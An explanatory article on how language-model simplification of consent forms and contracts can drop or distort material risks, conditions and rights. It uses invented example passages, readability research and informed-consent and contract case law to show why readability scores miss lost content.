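# Keeping material content when language models simplify legal and medical documents

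## What does it mean to simplify a document without losing its content?

Text simplification means rewriting a text so that more people can understand it while its content stays the same. Writers and editors have long done this by hand. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do it in seconds, including for documents that people act on, such as surgical consent forms, customer contracts and loan disclosures.

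A rewrite can read well and still leave out a risk, a condition or a right on which the reader's decision depends. Such information is material content, meaning information that a reasonable reader in that position would probably find significant for the decision at hand. (Courts and regulators have their own tests for it, and these differ between medicine and commerce.)

### Hard documents and the people who have to read them

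Consent forms are hard to read partly because of how people assemble them. Warth (2026), in *Informed Consent Form Readability as Ethical Practice*, a training seminar for clinical researchers, lists the usual faults: text copied straight from the study protocol or grant application, dense layout, legal-sounding passive sentences, and unnecessary details. Contracts and disclosures often share these faults, but they are also hard to read because much of their meaning is in conditions and exceptions, which no style guide can remove. For example, a right may apply only within a time limit, and only if one condition is met and no exception applies. A drafter anticipating a dispute will want to keep all of these qualifications, often in one sentence.

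Nearly every adult has to deal with legal and medical documents, and many adults read poorly. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) tested people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. According to its report *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*, 26% scored at or below Level 1 in literacy, on a scale that runs up to Level 5. A reader at Level 1 can manage a single page of up to a few hundred words with little distracting information. The 9% who scored below Level 1 process meaning mostly sentence by sentence. Conditional information becomes frequent in the test's tasks only at Level 4, and about 12% of adults read at Level 4 or 5. Many readers below Level 4 can still follow a condition introduced by "unless", since readers at Level 2 can already weigh more than one criterion. But the Level 4 tasks place their conditions in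 long, dense texts, as many contracts do.

The American figures are slightly worse. NCES, the federal agency for education statistics, reports in *U.S. Adults Score on Par With International Average in Literacy Skills* (2024) that 28% of adults were at Level 1 or below in literacy in 2023, up from 19% in 2017. In numeracy the share was 34%, which matters for any form that states a risk as a number. The 2023 survey also counted people whose language barrier had kept them out of earlier rounds, so comparisons over time need some caution. But the OECD's *How many adults have low skills, and why does it matter?* shows that the share of American adults with low skills rose over the decade even without that group. Across all the countries it covers, 31% of adults are at or below Level 1 in literacy or numeracy, and they typically struggle with simple instructions and basic forms.

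Health literacy, the ability to find, understand, judge and use health information, is harder to measure. *Generic health literacy of adults in Germany* (Jordan and Löbl, 2026) reports that about 81% of adults there had lower health literacy in 2024, based on a survey of 26,817 people. *Factors associated with limited health literacy in a culturally diverse population* (Prinkey, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) used the same twelve questions in Finland and found rates of 15% in the general population and 42% among people of migrant origin. It also cites a European average of 63%. The gap between Germany and Finland probably doesn't reflect ability alone. The questionnaire asks people how difficult they find various tasks rather than testing them on those tasks, and the general Finnish sample consisted of people who took part in a health examination.

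Comparisons within one country are safer. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in *Health literacy in Korea* that 60.4% of adults had adequate health literacy, compared with only 40.3% of those aged 65 or over, who are also more likely to face surgery. The United States once tested health literacy with real tasks, but the data date from 2003. Kutner, Greenberg and colleagues (2006), in *The Health Literacy of America's Adults*, placed 53% of adults at the Intermediate level, where a reader can work out from a prescription label when to take a medicine. Another 12% scored higher. The OECD's tested literacy levels are the better guide for deciding how simple a document has to be.

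### Simplification, summary and easy-to-read text

Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, describe simplification as making a text easier for a broader range of people while retaining as much of the content as possible. Summarizing, by contrast, involves leaving content out on purpose. *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) makes the same distinction, describing the goal of summarization as a shorter text, even if the content changes.

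Length alone does not distinguish a simplified text from a summary, because a simplified text may be longer than its original when hard terms need explaining. A summary of a consent form can be useful, but it misleads a patient who takes it for the whole form, since nothing in it shows what the writer left out.

Simplified texts also differ in their intended readers. *SimplifyMyText* (Färber, Aghdam and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes plain language, which is for a general audience, from easy language, which is simplified further for people with cognitive or reading disabilities. English-speaking writers often call easy language "easy-read" or "easy-to-read". An easy-to-read consent form fits fewer ideas on a page, so its writer either needs more pages or is more tempted to cut content.

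### Two invented passages

Both passages in this part are invented, and the numbers in them are not medical or legal facts. The first could come from a consent form for liver surgery:

> Postoperative bile leakage occurs in approximately 5 of 100 patients and may necessitate percutaneous drainage or reoperation. Hepatic failure, which can be fatal, occurs in approximately 1 of 100 patients and with greater frequency in patients with cirrhosis. Anticoagulant therapy must be discontinued five days prior to surgery unless the treating cardiologist advises otherwise.

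Rewrite A is short and friendly:

> About 5 in 100 people have a bile leak, which may need a drain or another operation. Some people have liver problems. Stop your blood thinners five days before surgery.

Rewrite B uses short sentences too:

> About 5 in 100 people have a bile leak, which may need a drain or another operation. About 1 in 100 people have liver failure, which can cause death and is more likely if you have cirrhosis. Stop your blood thinners five days before surgery, unless your heart doctor says otherwise.

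The original contains six facts.

| Fact in the original | Rewrite A | Rewrite B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bile leak in 5 of 100 patients | Conveyed | Conveyed |
| 2. A leak may need a drain or another operation | Conveyed | Conveyed |
| 3. Liver failure in 1 of 100 patients | Distorted ("some people", "liver problems") | Conveyed |
| 4. Liver failure can be fatal | Omitted | Conveyed |
| 5. The risk is higher with cirrhosis | Omitted | Conveyed |
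| 6. Stop blood thinners five days before surgery unless the cardiologist says otherwise | Exception omitted | Conveyed |

A rewrite omits a fact when it does not convey it, and distorts a fact when it conveys it with a changed meaning. Distortions can be harder to spot because the rewrite still has a statement where the fact was. Färber and colleagues showcase their system, which runs on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, with an example that contains a distortion. The original, a research abstract, gives an image classifier a "top-5 error rate" of 17.0%, meaning that for 17.0% of the pictures the right label was not among the program's five best guesses. The rewrite keeps the number but changes its meaning, stating that the program makes a mistake "17.0% of the top five times".

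An unsupported addition is a statement in the rewrite that the original neither contains nor implies. "Most bile leaks heal on their own" would be one here, even if it is true. A gloss such as "cirrhosis (scarring of the liver)" is a borderline case because it adds words but only explains a term already in the original. A strict ban on additions would rule out much of what makes a text easier to read.

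To measure how much content a rewrite keeps, a checker first splits the original into claims, each a separately checkable fact, obligation, condition or exception. Coverage is the share of those claims that the rewrite conveys correctly. If the six facts are the claims, coverage is 2 of 6 for Rewrite A and 6 of 6 for Rewrite B. A stricter checker would split the sixth fact into an instruction and its exception, which would raise Rewrite A's coverage from 33% to 43% (3 of 7) with no change to its text. A coverage figure therefore means little without the list of claims behind it, and there is no agreed procedure for drawing up that list. *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?* (2023) found no standardized framework for measuring "adequacy", researchers' term for the faithful transfer of meaning.

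Checklist completeness is the share of legally or ethically required topics that a document addresses, regardless of what the original said. Suppose a hospital's checklist covers common complications, serious complications and preparation for surgery. Rewrite A has a line on each, so a lenient reviewer would give it 3 out of 3, even though a patient with cirrhosis could read it without learning that the operation might kill them. Conversely, if the original never mentioned alternatives to surgery, a perfect rewrite would have full coverage but fail a checklist that includes them.

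The second invented passage is a contract clause:

> The Customer may cancel this Agreement within fourteen (14) days of delivery and shall receive a full refund, provided that the goods remain unused. Cancellation after that period shall incur a charge of 20% of the purchase price, save where the goods are defective.

A poor rewrite reads:

> You can cancel within 14 days and get your money back.

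The rewrite is correct for a customer who cancels on day ten with the goods still in their box. A customer who has used the goods will expect a refund that the contract does not provide for. A customer who discovers on day twenty that the goods are defective will probably assume it is too late to cancel, although the contract allows cancellation without the charge. The rewrite also omits when the 14 days start, so a reader may count from the order instead of the delivery.

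### What readability formulas measure

People who want to know whether a rewrite is easier often start with a readability score, an estimate of reading difficulty that software usually computes from sentence length and word length. A common choice is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which estimates the American school grade a reader needs. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, produced it for the US Navy. They gave 531 enlisted personnel a standard reading test, along with passages from training manuals in which every fifth word was missing. There were 18 passages, and each person got nine. A passage received the lowest grade at which half of the readers filled in at least 35% of the gaps correctly. Fitting those grades to the passages' sentence and word lengths gave the formula:

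grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Rewrite B has 54 words, 6 sentences and 84 syllables, if "100" counts as one word with three syllables. That is 9 words per sentence and 1.556 syllables per word:

0.39 × 9 + 11.8 × 1.556 − 15.59 = 6.3

Now delete the sentence about cirrhosis. It has 9 words and 14 syllables, which happen to be the averages of the whole passage, so 45 words, 5 sentences and 70 syllables remain and the grade is still exactly 6.3. Delete the exception about the heart doctor instead, and the grade improves to 5.7. The original scores 17.7 and Rewrite A scores 6.4, practically the same as Rewrite B, and Kincaid and colleagues themselves put the accuracy of such formulas at no better than one grade. The formula cannot register a lost fact because its only inputs are three counts from a single text. The original document appears nowhere in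 it. (Other automatic scores do compare a rewrite with its original, and they have problems of their own.)

The same thing happens in real rewrites. Warth presents a paragraph from a consent form about birth companions that editing lowered from grade 11.7 to grade 5.8. The original says that support usually starts when the woman is in active labor at the hospital. The edited version leaves out "at the hospital", so a woman who reads it might reasonably expect the companion to come to her home.

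A writer can also lower the grade without making the text easier to read. Kincaid and colleagues already noted that it is easy to cut sentences in two. Tanprasert and Kauchak took the output of older simplification systems, put a period at a random place in every sentence and replaced each sentence's longest word with "the". These changes ruined the text, but they lowered the grade of one system's output from 5.0 to 0.2.

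The formula is a poor match for readers' impressions even on ordinary prose. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025) found that it was the most popular measure in research on plain-language summaries, and compared it with human ratings of reading ease for 60 summaries of scientific papers. The correlation was 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement. The best formula, Dale-Chall, which checks words against a list of familiar ones, reached 0.37. Ratings of the same texts by Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, reached 0.56. People gave one summary 4.05 out of 5, but most formulas graded it at college level or harder, probably because it names "acute respiratory distress syndrome". The summary also explains the term, which the formulas don't take into account.

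Readability formulas can disagree about which of two texts is easier. *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025) compares biomedical simplifications by Mistral and QWen models with human ones. Its Flesch-Kincaid scores are grade 12.7 for the human versions and 11.5 for QWen's, so QWen's look easier. Its Dale-Chall scores reverse that order, with 9.4 for the human versions and 12.4 for QWen's. A hospital's requirement for "eighth-grade level" text is therefore imprecise unless it names a formula. *Senseful Consense* (2026), a study of plain-language cookie banners, still presents such formulas as ways to assess how comprehensible a text is.

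Readability measures are a weak guide to whether a simplified text keeps its meaning. *Readability Measures and Automatic Text Simplification* (Cardon and Doğruöz, 2025) compares more than a thousand of them with human judgments. For single sentences, the measure most strongly correlated with preserved meaning was the change in word variety between original and rewrite, with an absolute correlation of 0.43. Plain word counts did almost as well. Raters tended to find less of the meaning preserved when the rewrite had cut more words, but a word count can't identify which fact is missing. None of these measures tests comprehension, which is what readers can correctly answer about a document after reading it, as distinct from how easy they say it was to read.

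Vehomäki and Kaski (2026), in *Automatic Simplification of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures Descriptions*, show that a simplified text can have a lower reading grade but lose content. In April 2025 they had GPT-4o, a model since superseded, simplify 40 short notices about software security flaws. The average reading grade fell from 12.45 to 9.49. The texts grew from 44 words to 55, but the average number of named items in them, such as tools and techniques, fell from 2.6 to 1.65. In one notice the model rounded version 4.3000000025 to 4.3. Security experts clearly approved only five of the 40 rewrites for both ease of reading and meaning.

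## Which risks and facts must a consent form convey?

Courts usually face this question when a patient suffers a complication that nobody had mentioned, sues, and argues that a warning would have changed the decision. Courts in English-speaking countries have used two standards to decide whether the doctor should have given that warning. Under the professional standard, doctors must tell patients what doctors customarily disclose. The patient standard instead requires them to disclose what a reasonable person in the patient's position would want to know.

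### From medical custom to the patient's needs

The best-known professional standard is the Bolam test, named after a 1957 English case. Under this test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice they followed, even if other doctors do things differently. The test suits diagnosis and treatment, where competent doctors often disagree. *Sidaway* (1985) concerned a 1–2% risk of damage to the spine and nerve roots. Most of the judges in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the test to warnings about risks as well, though they disagreed about how strictly to apply it.

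In the United States, the D.C. Circuit had already rejected the professional standard for warnings in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). The patient was a 19-year-old man with back pain. His surgeon, William Spence, recommended spinal surgery and, according to the patient, mentioned no risks. When the patient's mother asked whether the operation was serious, Spence answered "not anymore than any other operation". The day after surgery, the patient fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he could not move his legs. Spence testified that about 1% of these operations lead to paralysis even without a fall. He considered it bad practice to tell patients this because it might deter them from surgery they needed.

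The trial judge had ended the case before it reached the jury. The appeals court ordered a new trial and gave two main reasons for refusing to judge Spence by medical custom. It doubted that doctors had a real custom about warnings, since a medical witness may be describing only a personal habit. It also objected that this standard lets doctors control how much a patient learns, although the decision about the operation belongs to the patient.

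Under the court's own test, a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant when deciding about the treatment. The test counts only what the doctor knows or should know about that position. Doctors must disclose material risks, the alternatives, and what will probably happen without treatment, even if the patient does not ask. They need not list every remote risk, or dangers most people already know about, such as infection after surgery.

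The High Court of Australia's *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992) widened the test. Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since a childhood injury. Christopher Rogers, an eye surgeon, offered to operate on that eye to improve its appearance and probably its sight. The operation caused an inflammation called sympathetic ophthalmia in her good left eye, and she lost all sight in it. The inflammation follows about one in 14,000 such operations, or slightly more after an injury like hers. Whitaker had questioned Rogers "incessantly" about complications and had asked whether something could cover her good eye during surgery. She had never asked whether an operation on one eye could harm the other, and some reputable doctors testified that a warning was needed only if she asked that exact question.

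The court upheld an award of more than 800,000 Australian dollars. It ruled that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The judges also found an inconsistency in the English approach. English judges let medical opinion decide what doctors should disclose, yet said that doctors must answer direct questions truthfully. Under a purely professional standard, a patient's question should make no difference, because it does not change medical opinion.

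Britain followed with the UK Supreme Court's *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes who was expecting a large baby. Diabetic mothers have a 9–10% chance of shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's shoulders are too wide to pass through the pelvis. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, did not mention this risk. McLellan thought serious harm to the baby very unlikely, and believed if she warned every such patient, "everyone would ask for a caesarean section". The baby's shoulders got stuck. He was short of oxygen for 12 minutes and has cerebral palsy as a result.

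The Scottish courts applied the professional standard and ruled against Montgomery. The Supreme Court ruled for her, abandoned *Sidaway* and adopted the Australian test. Doctors must now take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks and of reasonable alternatives. Exceptions apply in emergencies, when patients make clear that they don't want to discuss the risks, and when the information would seriously damage the patient's health. A doctor may not use the last exception to stop a patient from making a choice the doctor considers wrong.

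British courts still use the professional standard only to decide what counts as a reasonable alternative. In the UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a cardiologist had not offered a 39-year-old man anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen. He had no pain when she saw him, and there was no clear diagnosis of inflammation around the heart. He died of a cardiac arrest the day after he went home. His family argued that she should have told him that the drugs were an option.

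The court dismissed the claim because a responsible body of medical opinion supported the cardiologist's view that the drugs were not a reasonable treatment for him. The judges gave the example of a condition with ten possible treatments, of which a doctor considers only four reasonable. If responsible medical opinion supports that view, the doctor need not mention the other six, but must tell the patient about all four, and about having no treatment if that is also reasonable. *Disappointingly clinical*, a commentary on the ruling, calls it inconsistent with *Montgomery* and warns that it could undo much of that case's progress. The UK Supreme Court had considered a similar objection and answered that identifying suitable treatments takes medical skill, just as identifying risks does. On either view, choosing the alternatives is a clinical decision, so someone who rewrites a form for readability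 has no basis for reducing four options to two.

American states are still split between the two standards, so wording that is adequate in one state may not be in another. Writing for the patient standard is safer, but it isn't a complete defense, because the D.C. Circuit accepted that a doctor may also be liable for withholding something the profession customarily discloses.

### Why a rare risk can be material

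No court in these cases set a percentage above which a risk becomes material. The D.C. Circuit's opinion cites several earlier American rulings, and comparing them with the later cases shows that a risk's probability is a poor predictor of how the court ruled.

| Case | Risk that the doctor did not disclose | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Montgomery* | Baby's shoulders stuck during birth | 9–10% | Disclosure required |
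| *Bowers v. Talmage* | Death, paralysis or other injury | 3% | Disclosure required |
| *Yeates v. Harms* | Loss of an eye | 1.5% | Doctor not liable |
| *Canterbury* | Paralysis | About 1% | Left to a jury |
| *Scott v. Wilson* | Loss of hearing | 1% | Disclosure required |
| *Starnes v. Taylor* | Perforated esophagus | 1 in 250 to 1 in 500 | Doctor not liable |
| *Rogers* | Inflammation that can blind the other eye | About 1 in 14,000 | Disclosure required |
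| *Stottlemire v. Cawood* | Aplastic anemia, a failure of the bone marrow | 1 in 800,000 | Doctor not liable |

These courts disagreed partly because not all of them used the patient standard, but the facts matter too. Whitaker faced more common risks than sympathetic ophthalmia, such as a detached retina, but none of them threatened both eyes. She also didn't need the operation, and had lived a normal life with one good eye for almost 40 years.

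The UK Supreme Court lists what a doctor should consider besides probability: the nature of the risk, its effect on the patient's life, how much the benefits matter to the patient, the alternatives, and the risks of those alternatives. The Scottish judges had looked mainly at the chance of a grave injury to the baby, which was about 1 in 500 for nerve damage to the arm and lower still for cerebral palsy. The Supreme Court also considered the emergency itself, in which doctors may have to push the baby back into the womb or cut through a joint in the mother's pelvis. A planned cesarean, by contrast, carries almost no risk for the baby.

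The D.C. Circuit also noted that two or more risks may together lead a patient to refuse, even if no single one would. Telling a language model to "leave out risks below 1%" would therefore be unsafe under the patient standard, and would have removed the risk that mattered most to Whitaker. A better rule of thumb is in the General Medical Council's 2008 guidance, which the Supreme Court cites. The Council, which regulates British doctors, says doctors must mention serious outcomes even if they are very unlikely, and should mention less serious complications if they are frequent.

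### The tests applied to the liver-surgery passage

Rewrite A conveyed only two of the six facts in the invented consent passage. Under the professional standard, a court couldn't tell whether that is enough from the text alone and would have to hear from liver surgeons. If a responsible body of them tells patients about bile leaks and says only that "liver problems" can occur, Rewrite A might meet the standard. Answers under the patient standard are firmer, although a judge could still disagree with any of them.

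A 5% chance of a bile leak is very probably material, because most people associate surgery with infection but not with bile leaks. The possible need for a drain or another operation is also material, because a reader who has never heard of a bile leak can't otherwise judge how bad one would be. In *Montgomery*, too, the procedures for dealing with the complication were part of what made it significant.

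The 1% chance of liver failure resembles the 1% chance of paralysis in *Canterbury*. That court left it to a jury to decide whether the doctor had to disclose the risk, but British judges have since been more definite. The UK Supreme Court quotes Lord Bingham in *Chester v Afshar* (2004), who said that a surgeon had a duty to warn of a 1–2% risk of a seriously adverse result. "Some people have liver problems" would hardly meet that duty, since a reader could take it to mean an abnormal blood test. The fact that liver failure can be fatal is the easiest of the six to classify, because the D.C. Circuit said in *Canterbury* that even a very small chance of death may well be significant.

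The higher risk with cirrhosis may be the most important fact in the passage for a patient who has cirrhosis, just as having only one good eye made the operation's risk more serious for Whitaker, but it probably isn't material to other patients. Someone rewriting a standard form does not know who will receive it, so the fact has to stay in unless a clinician adds it for each patient it concerns.

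The instruction about blood thinners is harder to classify. The disclosure tests concern the decision to have a treatment, and few patients would refuse surgery because they have to stop a medicine five days earlier. So the exception for patients whose cardiologist advises otherwise may not be a "material risk" in the courts' sense. But doctors also have a duty to give patients proper instructions, which the D.C. Circuit describes alongside the duty to warn. In Rewrite A, the instruction to stop the medicine applies to everyone, including patients whose cardiologist would advise against it. A reviewer who checked only for material risks would miss this error, which could harm a patient before the operation.

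### Information has to be understandable

A doctor cannot satisfy these tests by telling the patient everything. The UK Supreme Court said that doctors do not fulfill their duty by "bombarding the patient with technical information" that the patient cannot reasonably grasp. Later, in *McCulloch*, it quoted the British Medical Association's argument that too much information can be as unhelpful as too little. The High Court of Australia likewise expected doctors to adapt their explanation to the patient's apparent ability to understand it.

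None of these courts required proof that the patient had understood, only that the doctor had taken reasonable care. According to the D.C. Circuit, a doctor who makes a reasonable effort to convey enough information has met this duty, even if the patient does not fully grasp it. The court thought nearly every patient could understand a non-technical explanation, which is optimistic given how many adults read poorly.

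The original liver passage, at a reading grade of 17.7, could thus fail to inform a patient even though it contains every fact. Simplifying it and leaving out immaterial facts both serve the doctor's duty. But the courts let doctors filter information by how much it matters to the patient, and a sentence that is hard to read can still matter a great deal.

### Written rules for research

For medical research, regulations set out the consent requirements. The main American one is the Common Rule, which applies to research that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and many other federal bodies conduct or support. Its consent provisions are in section 46.116 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *General requirements for informed consent* (2019). Participants must receive the information in language they understand. They must also receive the information a reasonable person would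 want when deciding whether to take part, which makes the patient standard a regulatory requirement.

The rule then lists basic elements that a consent form has to contain:

- that this is research, with its purpose, duration and procedures, and which procedures are experimental
- the reasonably foreseeable risks
- the benefits that participants or others can reasonably expect
- alternative treatments that might help the participant
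- how far the researchers will keep records confidential
- for research with more than minimal risk, whether there is compensation or treatment for injuries
- whom to contact with questions or after an injury
- that taking part is voluntary, and that refusing or leaving carries no penalty
- whether researchers may later use identifiable data or samples, stripped of identifiers, in other studies

A consent form must also cover other elements where relevant, such as extra costs to the participant. A form can mention an element without informing the participant, for instance by saying only that "there are some risks".

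Consent forms may not contain exculpatory language, which makes participants give up legal rights or appear to. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates trials of drugs and medical devices, has the same ban in *Informed Consent of Human Subjects*, part of the Code of Federal Regulations. A careless simplification could violate this ban. Suppose a form says, "The hospital has no program to compensate participants for injuries. You do not give up any legal rights by signing." If a model shortens this to "The hospital will not pay if you are hurt", it omits the statement that participants keep their legal rights, and the remaining sentence may look like a waiver.

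Since its 2017 revision, the Common Rule has also required forms to open with a "concise and focused presentation of the key information" that would help someone understand why they might or might not want to take part. The rest of the form must support that understanding too, not merely list isolated facts.

European law puts more weight on the conversation with the participant. Under Article 29 of the EU Clinical Trials Regulation (Regulation 536/2014), the information must be "comprehensive, concise, clear, relevant, and understandable to a layperson". It must cover the trial's nature, benefits, risks and inconveniences, the right to withdraw, the alternatives and the arrangements for compensation. A qualified member of the research team must explain it in an interview, where the team must also verify that the participant has understood. The Common Rule requires an opportunity for discussion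 but does not require the team to verify understanding. Unlike the Common Rule, Article 29 does not require key information to come first.

### The American draft guidance on key information

In March 2024 the FDA and the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the HHS office that oversees the Common Rule, published a joint draft, *Key Information and Facilitating Understanding in Informed Consent*, on how to write a consent form's opening section. They recommend keeping the section to a few pages at most. It need not contain every required element, but any it omits must appear later in the form. The agencies also suggest asking patients which elements they consider key for a particular study.

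The agencies recommend naming the most common and the most serious risks, on the first page of the section if possible. If other risks appear only later, the opening section should state this and give a page number or link. It should probably also cover the benefits, the alternatives, the costs, what happens after an injury, and practical details such as the number of visits and whether some participants will receive a placebo. An appendix gives a sample, and researchers have since tested a form based on it in a trial.

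The agencies invited comments until April 30, 2024. They reissued the draft in February 2025 after changing one paragraph to comply with an executive order on gender. In February 2026, the FDA still listed it as a draft that was not for implementation. Even a final version would only be advice. The Common Rule's key-information requirement is already binding, but the FDA has only proposed adding the same wording to its own regulations, which still lacked it in June 2026. A company running a privately funded drug trial could therefore have no federal duty to put key information first.

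### What a signed form proves

A signed consent form does not prove that the doctor adequately warned the patient of the risks. In *Canterbury*, the patient's mother signed the form when she reached the hospital, after the operation was over. The High Court of Australia distinguishes two claims that a patient might bring. A claim for battery, meaning treatment without permission, fails if the patient consented after the doctor explained in broad terms what the procedure was, and a signed form is good evidence of such consent. A patient who agreed to the operation can still win a claim for negligence in failing to warn. The UK Supreme Court said that "routinely demanding her signature on a consent form" does not fulfill a doctor's duty.

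The form still matters as evidence of what the doctor "actually said or failed to say", which the D.C. Circuit considers the ultimate question. If doctor and patient remember the conversation differently, a form that names liver failure supports the doctor, and one that mentions only "liver problems" supports the patient. Legislators can also give the form more weight than judges have. Under Florida's Medical Consent Law, a signed consent that meets the statute's conditions creates a presumption of valid consent, which the patient can try to rebut.

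### Who answers for a risk that a model dropped?

No court appears to have ruled on a consent form that lost a risk when a language model simplified it. Existing cases suggest that a patient would first have a claim against the doctor, who has the duty to inform. A surgeon who gave patients a machine-written version without reading it would struggle to show reasonable care. The position is less clear if the hospital had checked and approved that version and the surgeon relied on it. Even then, the surgeon could have mentioned the missing risk when talking with the patient.

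Hospitals could be liable too. Both British claims were against health boards, and McCulloch's family argued that the board was responsible for its cardiologist's negligence. The D.C. Circuit expressly left open whether a hospital has a separate duty to disclose risks. None of the four judgments covers software suppliers, so a claim against the company behind the model would have to rest on other law, such as its contract with the hospital or product liability. In research, the investigator must obtain consent, and an ethics committee has to approve changes to the form before anyone uses them, so a rewrite should get at least one human review.

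Patients can also paste a complete form into a chatbot themselves. If they do, the doctor has still supplied the information, and nothing in the four cases makes doctors answerable for what a patient's own software leaves out. But a doctor who ignores a misunderstanding revealed by the patient's questions is in a weak legal position, because the Australian and British judges gave great weight to concerns that patients had voiced.

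Omitting a risk from a consent form creates liability only if the risk materializes and causes harm, and a warning could have changed the patient's decision. The D.C. Circuit asks whether a prudent person in the patient's position would have refused the treatment. In *Montgomery*, the court considered what the patient herself would have chosen, and McLellan had testified that Montgomery would "no doubt" have requested a cesarean. A hospital could therefore use a faulty rewrite for years without facing a claim, especially if the missing risk is as rare as the one in Whitaker's case, so a lack of lawsuits is poor evidence that its forms are complete.

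## Which terms must survive in a contract or disclosure?

The wording of a contract creates the rights and duties it describes, so a rewrite can change what a customer owes, whereas a consent form is mainly evidence of what a doctor told a patient. How much a lost condition matters depends on how people use the rewrite. A company may adopt it as the new contract or hand it out as a summary alongside the old one. Customers may also paste the contract into a chatbot and read a version the company has never seen.

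### When the rewrite replaces the contract

*New York's Plain English Law* (Moukad, 1980) quotes one clause from Citibank's consumer loan forms before and after the bank introduced new forms in January 1975. The old clause let the bank demand immediate repayment of the whole loan on about eight grounds. For example, it could do so if the borrower missed a payment, broke another term, died or became insolvent, or if the bank were simply to "deem itself to be insecure". The new wording was "I'll be in default if I don't pay an installment on time", and Citibank dropped most of the other grounds.

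The new form has poor coverage as a simplification, but it misled no one, because it was itself the contract and Citibank had chosen to give up protections it rarely used. A model that dropped the same protections by accident would change the contract just as much. If it dropped one of the borrower's rights instead, the borrower would lose that right unless legislation also guarantees it. The old text would be little help in either case, because the parol evidence rule (summarized in a case headnote on the Ninth Circuit's website) prevents either side from using earlier agreements to contradict a complete written contract.

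If the new wording is unclear, courts usually interpret it against the company that wrote it. In the EU, Article 5 of *Council Directive 93/13/EEC on unfair terms in consumer contracts* (1993) requires the interpretation most favorable to the consumer when a term's meaning is in doubt. Suppose a seller adopted the poor rewrite of the invented cancellation clause, "You can cancel within 14 days and get your money back." A customer could argue, probably successfully, that the 14 days start at delivery rather than at the order. The seller would also owe refunds for used goods, because it promised the money back unconditionally. Blaming the model would not help, since the seller chose to offer those terms.

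### When the rewrite is the company's summary

If a company publishes a summary alongside a contract, the contract normally governs. The US Supreme Court took this view of pension plans in *CIGNA Corp. v. Amara* (2011). As SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* recounts, in 1998 the insurer CIGNA replaced its employees' retirement annuity, which was based on salary and length of service, with a lump sum built up from annual contributions and interest. According to Computerwoche's *A strict new ERISA lesson*, the summary given to employees did not tell them that CIGNA's opening deposit fell short of the full value of what they had already earned.

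The lower courts had treated the summary as part of the plan, but the Supreme Court disagreed. ThinkAdvisor's *CIGNA Wins Big in Supreme Court* (2011) quotes its conclusion about such summaries, that "their statements do not themselves constitute the terms of the plan". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Retirement Plans* (2011), one of the Court's reasons was that federal pension law requires summaries to be simple, and they would no longer be simple if they were binding. Lawyers would presumably add every qualification back in if they knew that each sentence could bind the company.

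CIGNA could still have to compensate its employees. Greenberg Traurig's *Supreme Court Identifies Remedies Under ERISA for Employees* notes that relief may be available for a misleading summary even if the plan is accurate. The Supreme Court suggested that judges could correct the plan's terms, hold the company to its own statements, or make it pay for the loss. It then sent the case back to the lower courts.

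For ordinary sales in the United States, the main authority on misleading summaries is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) warns that accurate text further down may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline, and that routine disclaimers may not correct it either. If reasonable consumers could read a statement in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false reading. A seller who printed the poor rewrite above the full clause and added "full terms apply" would have little protection.

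Such notices make more sense for expert readers, such as lawyers, than for someone buying a washing machine, who probably wouldn't know what to do with one. For example, EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, attaches a notice to its updated text of Directive 93/13, stating that this version "has no legal effect" and linking to the authentic one.

### When the reader asks a chatbot

If a customer uses a chatbot to simplify a contract, the original still governs, and a court would resolve any ambiguity from its wording. The seller did not write the chatbot's answer, so a customer who misses a deadline because of it normally has no claim against the seller, but may have a separate complaint if the original was too obscure to follow. A claim against the company behind the chatbot would depend on its terms of use, local consumer and product liability law, and whether the customer reasonably relied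 on the answer.

A seller that provides the chatbot, however, is explaining its own contract to its own customers, and should expect the chatbot's summaries to be treated like ones its staff wrote. Customers may not notice whether a summary came from the chatbot or from staff. Zimina-Poirot, Gledhill and Bouyé (2025), in *Towards Clear, Simple, and Inclusive Legal Language*, expect chatbots to generate a lot of simplified text "on the fly", and ask whether readers will be able to tell which versions a person has checked.

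### Tests of materiality

Only some omissions from a contract summary have legal consequences. American contract, securities and consumer law each have a materiality test, with slightly different thresholds.

The contract test comes from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential statement of American contract law by the American Law Institute. Under section 162, a false statement is material if it would be likely to make a reasonable person agree to the contract, or if the speaker knows it would be likely to make this particular person agree. The Australian test for medical risks has a similar second part. A customer whom the seller deliberately deceived can escape the contract without proving materiality. But a lecture on the subtitling site Amara explains that the customer must prove materiality if the statement was careless or innocent. A model's unnoticed error would usually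 be careless or innocent, so the materiality test would often decide the case.

An omission can make a statement false. *Misrepresentation* (2021), a model jury instruction from Massachusetts, counts a "misleading half-truth" as a false statement. A promise of "your money back" is a half-truth if it leaves out that the refund applies only to unused goods. That condition would probably be material to someone who plans to try a mattress at home before deciding whether to keep it.

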